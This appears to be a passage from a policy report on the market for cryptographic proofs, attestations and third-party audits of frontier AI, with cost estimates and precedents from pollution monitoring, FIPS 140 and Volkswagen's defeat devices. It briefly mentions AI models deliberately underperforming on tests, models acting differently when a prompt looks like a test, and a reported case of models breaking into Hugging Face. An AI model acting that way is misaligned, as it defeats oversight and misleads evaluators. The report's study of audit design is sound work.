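- employees overrule the model, and for whom
- 76 per cent is good enough for decisions about people's homes

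Policharla illustrates the unfairness problem with health insurance. Income, number of dependants, age and location often predict a person's gender and race well, so leaving gender and race out of the data doesn't make a model fair. A lender could prove that its approval rates for two groups differ by less than an agreed margin, but only if it has reliable data on who belongs to which group.

Zero-knowledge proofs need little computation for small models, but small models are also the easiest to inspect. An authority with the right to see this lender's model could copy its 7,800 parameters and run the test itself in less than a second. Buyers of a proof are more likely to be parties without that right, such as a bank that buys scores from another company or an investor who buys the loans.

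### What companies sell

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveyed the evidence that customers can get from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, relying on product documentation saved in May. None of the four sold zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers. Ansari rates the technique as needing research and development, which on his scale means roughly five to ten years. The survey doesn't cover specialist proof companies, and anyone can already use tools such as ezkl to produce these proofs for small models. It also predates Song's prototype, which is still far from a product.

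Ansari expects attested answers sooner, in about two to three years, because the chips and cloud services already exist. Google sells enclaves to companies for running their own software, but a customer who calls Gemini through Vertex AI doesn't get an attestation of the model that answered. Ansari considers this a product decision, not a technical barrier. Without that attestation, the tests in August 2026 don't help an ordinary customer check that the tested model is the one in service. He also found that none of the companies cryptographically signed the results of its evaluation tools, so anyone relying on a test score has to trust the company that reported it.

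A second person rated 7 of Ansari's 20 mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating, so the categories are reasonably stable but not precise forecasts. His finding about what the four companies documented is more reliable than his estimate of when they will offer more.

Smaller companies already sell evidence for compliance. The best-known example is probably OPAQUE, a San Francisco company whose customers run AI models and agents on sensitive data. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OPAQUE and TII Launch Open Standard for Verifiable AI Governance* reported that version 3.0 of its platform would go on general sale in July 2026. The company claims the platform produces cryptographic evidence that every action an AI system took followed preset rules. It launched an open standard for such records with the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi. According to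 Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity*, the standard and two implementations are open to anyone.

In slides for a 2026 conference, OPAQUE promises to "Deliver math to your auditor. Not promises." But its evidence depends on trusted hardware, not on a zero-knowledge proof. According to AMD's *From Risk to Resilience* (2026), OPAQUE's platform relies on AMD processors for memory encryption and attestation. An auditor who accepts this evidence therefore has to trust the chip maker instead of OPAQUE or its customer.

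OPAQUE also claims that its evidence aligns with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to Channel Post MEA's *OPAQUE Acquires Cryptographic AI Technology from TII*. Buyers should read this claim narrowly, since the Act doesn't require attested records. The platform could help a company show which software ran and that it applied a rule, such as keeping patient records within one country. But it can't show that the company chose the right rules, which is what many of the Act's duties are about.

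Cloud companies sell the underlying machines. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June 2026 that Google Cloud was extending its confidential computing to more AI hardware. In August, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical AI, that runs in enclaves (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). This use is close to a regulatory test, since a hospital can test a company's model on patient records without showing the company the records or seeing the model's code.

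Hospitals have a reason to buy these tests without any AI law, but a legal requirement for them might come through standards. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and intends to use the results in voluntary standards and guidance. If an agency or an insurer later named such a standard in a contract, suppliers would know what kind of evidence to buy.

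## Estimating the size of the market

The yearly revenue of the companies that sell proofs is the product of three numbers: how many companies a law or contract requires to provide evidence, what a proof costs per year, and what share of those companies would choose a proof when the authority would accept something cheaper. If a law covers 1,000 companies, a proof costs €5,000 a year, and 2 per cent of the companies choose one, the sellers earn €100,000 a year. The other 980 companies also spend money on compliance, but it goes to lawyers, auditors and their own staff.

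The law sets the number of buyers, and technology largely sets the price. The last number, the substitution share, depends on what evidence the authority accepts. It is close to zero if the authority accepts a signed statement and reaches 100 per cent if it accepts only a proof. Nobody seems to have measured this share, so an estimate of the market has to cover several possible values.

### What an audit costs at each level

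*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates audit prices for the largest developers at the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

An AAL-1 audit examines one AI system. The auditors use it from outside, as a customer would, but they can also test several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch off its safety filters. The company gives them an organisation chart and written statements on topics such as how it trained the model. They run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and interview a few key staff. They can find dangers that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not abilities that take skill to draw out, training runs the company hasn't mentioned, or anything it deliberately hides.

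At AAL-2, auditors examine the company as well as its systems. They get partial access to the internals of key models, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and documents on past incidents. They repeat some of the company's tests, check whether models deliberately underperform on tests, and compare written policy with what staff tell them. To find out whether the audited model is the one customers use, they compare statistical patterns in the two models' behaviour. An AAL-2 audit can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked test results, but it can miss secret training runs, skilful fraud, and problems in areas the auditors didn't sample.

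AAL-3 is a multi-year engagement in which auditors may examine any system or decision. They have full access to every model and the training data, and monitor the company's models and computing continuously. Cryptographic evidence first appears at this level, in logs and compute accounting that the auditors can trace to their source, for instance through proof of training. Such an audit should catch most concealment, including large undeclared training runs if the compute accounting is good enough. It could still fail if someone tampered with the monitoring equipment or the chips, or if several parties colluded.

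AAL-4 assumes that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of resources to do so. Tamper-evident logs cover all its infrastructure, chips attest to the software they run, and auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, and whistleblowers can earn a reward for reporting undeclared compute. This should reveal even fairly small hidden training runs. A company could still evade detection through methods the designers didn't anticipate or an unknown weakness in the cryptography.

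| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Readiness expected in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Several months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment soon |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment soon |

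Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The estimates cover the engagement itself, so a developer that also had to fit new hardware in its data centres might well pay more. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer, and think the most advanced companies should soon move to AAL-2. A frontier developer could follow this advice completely without any cryptographic evidence.

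### Were the 2026 dates met?

The forecast for AAL-2 was partly right. Between March and June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. This is far more access than AAL-1 requires. But the Frontier Risk Report concentrated on what the models could do, how they behaved and how well the companies monitored them, while AAL-2 also covers how a company makes and follows its safety decisions.

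Access improved in the autumn. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR's staff still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture, so they don't have the full access AAL-3 calls for.

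OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and partly trained models among the things the assessors may see. These pilots are shorter. Apollo has six people there for four months, and Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, may speak only to certain staff, and won't check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Checking whether a company keeps such commitments is a central part of AAL-2.

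Parts of AAL-2 exist at a few companies, but accredited auditors using standard methods don't yet offer it as a service. Brundage and colleagues had said its arrival depended on investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets, and companies and evaluators were still negotiating over trade secrets in October. AAL-3 isn't due yet, but the early 2027 date looks optimistic. Published accounts of the new arrangements describe staff, documents and access to models, but don't mention cryptographic logs or compute accounting.

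Some of this work also brings in no revenue. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access to their models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture for its evaluations, while the nonprofits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own money. Brundage and colleagues would not let the audited company pay for audits at AAL-3, so somebody would first have to set up a fund or a levy.

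### The developers that Illinois will audit

Illinois requires yearly audits of large frontier developers from January 2028. The six companies that signed the White House Accord are a reasonable starting point for estimating the number of buyers. Some of them may not meet the Illinois definition, but the law also covers any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in Illinois can use, so a few other American and foreign companies may qualify. Ten buyers is a fair guess.

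The number of models will grow faster than the number of companies. Mondaq reports a projection that about 30 models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. If the law required an AAL-1 audit of each model, 200 models would bring auditors $60 million to $120 million. But Illinois requires only one audit of each company a year, however many models it has.

The next table assumes that there are ten developers, that "several million" means $5 million, and that cryptographic tools would account for a fifth of the price at AAL-3 and half at AAL-4.

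| Level | Price per developer per year | Total for ten developers | Part spent on cryptographic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | $3 million to $6 million | None |
| AAL-2 | $1 million | $10 million | None |
| AAL-3 | $5 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| AAL-4 | $5 million | $50 million | $25 million |

Audits in Illinois will probably be close to AAL-2, because the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 engagements would not count as audits under some standards in other fields. On these assumptions, the country's first compulsory audits of AI developers would be worth about $10 million a year. For comparison, AVERI, the nonprofit Miles Brundage founded to promote such audits, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute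 for independent AI safety audits*.

None of that $10 million would have to go to proofs. A developer that chose AAL-3 instead would pay about $4 million a year more than the law requires. That extra spending would exceed the largest fine for a repeated violation. The developer might still choose AAL-3 to reassure a big customer or after a serious incident. If one developer in ten did, the sellers of cryptographic tools would earn $1 million a year on average. With so few buyers, they would sell either nothing or one or two contracts in any given year.

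More state or national laws would not change this much, because they would mostly apply to the same few companies. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* predicts a bill in early 2027. Other countries may follow, since nearly 30 have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026).

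### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU has many more buyers. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission assumed that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000 to build. It estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 per system, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500.

The Commission also estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025. At €6,500 per system, that implies between about 15,000 and 77,000 systems. Verifying all of them once would cost roughly €80 million to €400 million at the middle of the Commission's price range. These estimates are old. The Commission based them on a draft of the Act, and most companies won't face the duties until December 2027 or later. Doubling the upper price to allow for inflation and later changes would still give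 at most €15,000 per system.

A budget of €5,000 has to cover the whole check. At €1,000 a day, it buys five days of a specialist's time, which is hardly enough to build a circuit for one model, let alone explain it to an assessor. Generating a proof for a lender's small credit model may take only minutes, but expert work makes up most of the cost. Providers would therefore need packaged software that produces the proof without a cryptographer's help.

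Suppose that 30,000 systems need a check every year and that the software costs €3,000 per system. A yearly check is a generous assumption, because the Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial change. Most of these providers are allowed to assess themselves, so they can use a declaration written by their own staff instead of a proof. A provider might still buy a proof if a customer wanted one, such as a bank that buys credit scores from it. If 1 per cent of providers did so, the sellers would have 300 customers and earn €900,000 a year.

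This is close to the Illinois figure, but the buyers are very different. A $1 million proof would take at most 0.2 per cent of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, whereas a €3,000 proof would add nearly 2 per cent to the cost of building an average high-risk system, whose provider may be a small company with only one product. The consultants' work that supported the Commission's estimates put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. A small company that has just paid for one is unlikely to spend more on evidence that nobody requires.

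The two groups would also buy different things. European providers would mostly want to prove the accuracy or identity of small models, while an AAL-3 audit needs an account of all the computing inside very large data centres. Selling thousands of the first product would do little to pay for the second.

### What the market surveys count

Governments and industry groups have measured a much larger market for AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems work as claimed. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British government counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK and estimated that they added about £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of them specialised in it, while the rest sold it alongside other work, such as consulting or software. The government also forecast that the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. The Department for Science,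 Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses the obstacles to a third-party assurance market and what the government might do about them.

In *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*, Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025) put the global market for software and services that manage AI governance and risk at about $2.1 billion in 2023. This includes tools that detect bias, explain a model's decisions or help a company follow new rules. They say Europe accounts for a notable share but give no number. Europe has 15 to 17 per cent of the world's AI activity, and the same share of this market would be $315 million to $357 million.

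Neither study reports how much companies spend on cryptographic proofs or attestations. The estimates above ($1 million for Illinois and €900,000 for the EU) add up to about 0.1 per cent of the $2.1 billion. The assurance market can therefore be large even if there is hardly any market for proofs. A forecast that AI governance spending will double is mostly a forecast of spending on consultants and record-keeping software.

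Forecasts of the wider AI market also disagree. Byrne and colleagues quote one in which the European market grows about 24 per cent a year, from €26.3 billion in 2024 to €186 billion by 2033. They describe another as more bullish because the market in it grows about 33 per cent a year, reaching €61 billion by 2030. But the first forecast implies a market of about €96 billion in 2030. The second implies a market of only about €11 billion in 2024, less than half the size in the first. The forecasters evidently counted different things, and comparing only the growth rates would wrongly suggest that the second forecast is for a larger market.

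Byrne and colleagues acknowledge that there are no independent data on the growth of trustworthy AI as a separate field, and infer from public investment and regulation that it is growing about as fast as AI generally. Companies that sell compliance tools have even more reason to define the market generously, since a large forecast helps them raise money. Their figures are useful for estimating the market for proofs only if they show what share of the total would be spent on cryptographic evidence.

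### Which assumption matters most

The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at the values used so far. For Illinois, the number of developers ranges from 6 to 25 and the price of proof from $500,000 to $3 million a year. For the EU, the number of systems ranges from 15,000 to 77,000 and the price from €1,000 to €7,500.

| What changes | Illinois: yearly revenue from proofs | EU: yearly revenue from proofs |
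|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million | €0.9 million |
| Number of buyers | $0.6 million to $2.5 million | €0.45 million to €2.3 million |
| Price | $0.5 million to $3 million | €0.3 million to €2.25 million |
| Substitution share, from none to all | Zero to $10 million | Zero to €90 million |

The substitution share matters most by a wide margin, especially in Europe. The table gives it the widest possible range, which increases its measured effect, but the range is realistic. A regulator could move the share from one end to the other by changing which evidence it accepts, while no regulator could multiply the number of frontier developers by ten. The US Defense Department made a similar change in evidence when it began to replace its suppliers' own statements with compulsory certificates.

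The largest estimate, €90 million, would require every high-risk provider in the EU to buy a proof. That is very unlikely, since many of the Act's duties call for judgements that nobody can turn into a calculation. A rule limited to claims that a computer can check, such as test scores or the identity of a model, would create a much smaller market. But if only 10 per cent of European providers had to prove one such claim, they would spend €9 million a year, ten times the estimate without a rule.

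### Reasons the market could grow faster

Proofs may become much cheaper as methods such as Song's improve, and packaged software would spread the cost of expert work over many customers. Revenue could still fall. If the price in Europe fell from €3,000 to €300 and the share of providers buying a proof rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the number of customers would rise from 300 to 1,500, but yearly revenue would fall from €900,000 to €450,000. That could be a better result for someone who wants the tools to be widely used and to improve, provided the sellers can survive on the lower income.

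Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices, need proofs less themselves, but they could create demand for them because readers of their reports can't see the records. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under their agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

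A proof could let an evaluator publish a finding while the developer keeps the evidence secret, which seems more promising than using proofs to replace auditors. Suppose Apollo concluded that a safety monitor had checked at least 99 per cent of the steps in a training run, and OpenAI didn't want anyone to see the logs. A proof based on a committed log could show readers the percentage and nothing else. It would not show that the monitor worked well, and it would depend on the log being complete, which the evaluators on site could check.

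More frequent reports would also help the market grow. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least quarterly. A team that must confirm the same facts four times a year has a reason to automate the work, and attested logs are one way to do it. Ordinary software run by the evaluators is another, and it may be easier to set up.

There is also more money for AI safety than the figures for audits suggest. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, or $200 million a year each. One per cent of one company's spending would be twice the whole Illinois estimate for proofs. Neither company has said that it will spend any of this on proofs, and most will presumably pay for research and staff. Accenture may also not remain an acceptable evaluator. It has a joint business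 group with Anthropic, and AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. If buyers accepted that rule, fewer large consultancies could compete for the work.

Finally, a developer could produce evidence once and use it to satisfy several laws. Suppose a proof costs $1 million and saves a quarter of the work in any audit that accepts it. If each audit costs $1 million, the proof saves $250,000 per audit, so a developer that needs only one audit should not buy it, one that needs four breaks even, and one that needs five saves money. Reuse can raise the substitution share from zero without any law requiring a proof, as long as the audits would otherwise repeat the same work and every auditor accepts the same evidence.

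Developers are not in that position yet. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an audit. Mondaq advises companies to run one compliance programme for all three, and OpenAI has already published a governance framework designed to match their requirements. Audit reports can also be reused, and California has told its agency to look for ways to accept reports that companies already have. If one auditor's report satisfies five authorities, the proof again saves only $250,000.

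## How a compliance market can buy weak proof

A rule that accepted only proofs would give the sellers of proofs the customers they lack. But those customers would want any proof that passes, and outsiders may learn very little from the cheapest one. In most compliance markets, the company that needs a certificate picks the checker, pays the fee and gains from a good result.

The fee is often a smaller part of the problem than the cost of failing. Suppose a strict assessor fails one client in five, a lenient one passes everybody, and a failure costs a company €100,000 in delayed sales. Hiring the strict assessor then costs an average of €20,000 on top of the fee, so the lenient one could charge several thousand euros more and still win the business. A company with a good product would pass either way, but it has no reason to pay for strictness if the regulator treats both certificates alike.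 Over time, strict assessors lose clients and either relax or leave the market, even if nobody takes a bribe.

Zero-knowledge proofs prevent one kind of leniency, because a program checks each proof by the same rules for every client. But people still choose the statement to be proved, the model it covers and the components that the verifier has to trust, and a seller who wants repeat business can make each of these choices in the client's favour.

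### Valid proofs that show little

A developer could prove that its training data contain no file on a list of protected works, even if the list has only twelve files. A developer could also exploit chance in test scores. Suppose a rule requires a score of at least 76 on a test of 100 questions and lets the developer supply the test. A model that gets 70 per cent of such questions right in the long run has about an 11 per cent chance of reaching 76 on any one set. A developer that quietly tries 20 sets has about a 91 per cent chance of passing at least one, and can then publish a sound proof of a true score. The rule could prevent this by having someone else draw the questions after the developer has committed to the model.

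A company has just as much freedom in choosing which models a proof covers. It may run a large model for paying customers and a smaller one for everyone else, both with search tools and hidden instructions. A proof about the large model alone, without tools, would be valid but would leave out most of what the public uses. If the seller charges per model, the company also saves money by naming as few as possible.

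The last weak point is a trusted component that the prover runs. If a company holds the key that signs its own attestations, each one is just a signed statement from the company. The double-blind tests of Gemini in August 2026 were much better, because the evaluators could check the software before sending their questions into what MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) calls "Google's enclave". AVERI, which ran one of the tests, gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. A buyer who saw only that a test had taken place in an enclave would learn that the method works but not how the model performed.

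### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of the problem with companies paying their own auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire certified auditors, who visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate.

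In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied how well this worked. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

To find the true levels, staff from independent engineering colleges visited plants without warning and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent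 of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The colleges visited these plants late in the second year of a two-year trial. When it began, in 2009, the researchers had picked about half of its 473 plants at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
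- The colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Auditors in the new scheme were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement wasn't just due to better auditors joining the scheme. The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest cut the most. The regulator already punished serious violators, sometimes by cutting off their electricity, so plants had reason to fear an accurate report.

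The new scheme cost about 21,000 rupees ($420) more per audit, which is cheap for that result, but it didn't end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, while the colleges reported 14 per cent there. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

### Monitors in American smokestacks

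The US Acid Rain Program shows that a mandate can create a market for good evidence even when the companies under scrutiny pay for it. Congress created the programme in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants. Plants needed one allowance for each ton they emitted, and they could trade allowances. Trading made sense only if a ton at one plant equalled a ton at another, so the law required continuous emission monitors, which sample the gas in the smokestack at least every 15 minutes. The programme covered 263 generating units in its first phase in 1995 and more than 2,000 by 2000. Their owners had to buy monitors, which gave equipment makers a large and predictable market.

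The plants bought the monitors, ran them and hired the specialists who tested them, so the programme had the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) addressed this through its data rules. Each monitor had to pass a daily check against gas of known concentration, and once or twice a year the specialists compared it with a separate set of instruments. Every quarter, plants sent the EPA their hourly readings in a standard electronic format that the agency's software could screen for errors. The agency could also compare the totals with the sulphur in the coal a plant had burned.

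Above all, bad evidence cost the plant money. When a monitor failed, the plant had to fill the gap with substitute figures, which were higher the less reliable the monitor had been. If the monitor had worked less than 80 per cent of the time, the plant had to report the highest concentration it could have emitted. Every extra ton it reported used up an allowance, and a plant that ran short paid a penalty of $2,000 a ton at a time when allowances cost less than $300. A plant therefore saved money by buying a monitor that rarely broke down.

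The testers remained a weak point, and in 2011 the EPA introduced minimum competency rules for them. Sulphur dioxide is also unusually easy to measure because it leaves through a known chimney and has known units, whereas nobody has agreed on a unit for the safety of an AI model.

### Validated cryptography

The nearest precedent in computing is FIPS 140, the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages keys. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use a validated module. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. Since 1995 they have issued more than 4,000 certificates.

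This mandate also created a market. According to NIST's early figures, the laboratories found security flaws in almost half of the first 164 modules they tested. A vendor that would otherwise have shipped a faulty module had to repair it first. Vendors chose and paid the laboratories, but the government's review limited how lenient a laboratory could be.

The laboratory tests only what is inside the boundary the vendor draws around the module, so the certificate doesn't cover the rest of the product. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a fault in the widely used OpenSSL software that let attackers read a server's memory. The fault lay outside OpenSSL's validated module, so a product could contain a module with a valid certificate and still leak secrets. Many vendors buy a validated module from someone else and advertise that their product has it "inside", which satisfies some buyers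 but shows little about the rest of the product.

Certificates also apply to particular versions. A vendor that repairs a module may need a new validation, which can take more than a year. Until then, an agency may have to choose between the validated version and the repaired one. An AI certificate tied to the fingerprint of one model would have the same problem, since developers update their models far more often than anyone could repeat a full assessment.

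### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test, even though the instruments were accurate. American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. When steering movement, speed, running time and air pressure matched the test conditions, the software switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

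The official test could have missed this for many more years. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In 2014 the university reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly complied. Volkswagen recalled its cars and claimed to have fixed them. California's regulator retested them, varied the test pattern and still found high emissions. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve the next year's models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. Europe has since added a test on public roads.

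Attestations would expose an AI developer that sent test questions to a more cautious model than its customers get. They wouldn't help if the model itself behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test, because its fingerprint would be the same. Even without cheating, AI tests are poor predictors of how models behave in real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting.

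### What separated the good mandates from the bad

| Mandate | Who chose and paid the checker | Who checked the results again | Did the test match real use? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The regulator, as a formality | Partly, on visits arranged in advance | 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat, trial | The researchers chose, and a pool paid | Engineering colleges, for 20 per cent of readings | Partly, on visits arranged in advance | False compliance fell by 80 per cent |
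| Acid Rain Program | The plant | The EPA, using hourly data and coal records | Yes, at all hours | Data good enough to support a market |
| FIPS 140 | The vendor | Two governments, for every report | For the module, but not the whole product | Real faults repaired, others outside the boundary |
| Diesel cars in the US | The manufacturer tested its own cars | Regulators, for some cars, on the same test | No | About 11 million cars worldwide with cheating software |

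Who pays the checker doesn't explain the outcomes on its own, because American power plants paid their own checkers and still produced good data. Re-checking mattered in every case, but it helped only when the second check could catch what the first had missed. Regulators who repeated Volkswagen's emissions test on the same rollers got the same wrong result.

Of the four mandates, only the Acid Rain Program made buyers lose money immediately when their evidence was poor. An AI rule could copy this by making developers count chips with missing logs as if they had spent the whole time training. That would work for a quantity such as compute, but claims about human oversight or a model's fairness have no obvious worst case to assume. Four mandates are too few to rank the causes, and the industries differ in many other ways.

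### The dispute over frontier evaluators

Only a few outside organizations evaluate frontier AI. Researchers had already questioned their independence, but the dispute grew in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring evaluators into their companies. Donors fund METR, the largest nonprofit evaluator, so it avoids the simplest conflict of interest, in which a company pays its own auditor. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It had fewer than 50 full-time staff. The for-profit evaluator Vals AI raised $40 million in August.

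METR depends on developers for access to their models, and even an evaluator that accepts no fee can lose that access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised a similar worry with CNBC, asking whether an auditor would lose its business after an unfavourable report.

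Access can also depend on individual employees. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. CNBC reported both accounts, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right. But if employees fear that talking to evaluators could lose them their jobs, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the contract allows.

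The sources of the donations are also disputed. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum are tied to the industry through donors and staff who move between them. For example, the head of one member organisation, Guidelight, used to be a policy adviser at OpenAI.

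The Forum's independence standard is called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (3 December 2026), Bak-Coleman claims that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also claims that the standard can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

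These gaps in the rule don't show that any evaluator has softened a report. METR took no payment for helping to write a detailed account of how OpenAI's models had broken into the website Hugging Face. METR says the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in its first Frontier Risk Report but had no editorial control. However, outsiders can't tell how much the withheld evidence would have mattered, so they have no good way to confirm or refute METR's independence.

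Bak-Coleman regards claims that AI will destroy humanity as crank ideas. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who wants to prevent human extinction, also criticizes evaluations. It argues that they became the safety community's flagship project and ended up helping the AI companies.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is more concerned with how laws use evaluators than with evaluators' motives. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from September, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A paper that the Center's Miranda Bogen co-wrote that month warns of capture, in which companies come to control their evaluators, and of "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford to follow and newcomers can't. It adds that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may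 miss harm to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A certificate that is easy to earn but that only large companies can afford does little for safety and still keeps out their competitors.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Several people have proposed paying evaluators from a common pool. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Her comparison has some support in a study cited by Duflo and colleagues, in which two rating agencies, one paid by bond sellers and the other by investors, disagreed more when the seller-paid agency had more business at stake. Her organisation wants an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators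 (Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026)). Anthropic also says that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources, though for now it pays Accenture directly.

If developers fund a pool voluntarily, the largest contributor can threaten to leave, and if a government funds it, ministers can cut the budget of an evaluator they dislike. A compulsory levy would avoid the first problem. Money may not be the hardest part, though, since audits of ten frontier developers at the second AI Assurance Level would cost about $10 million a year, and METR alone raised seven times that in six months. A pool also wouldn't give evaluators access, so they would need a legal right to enter.

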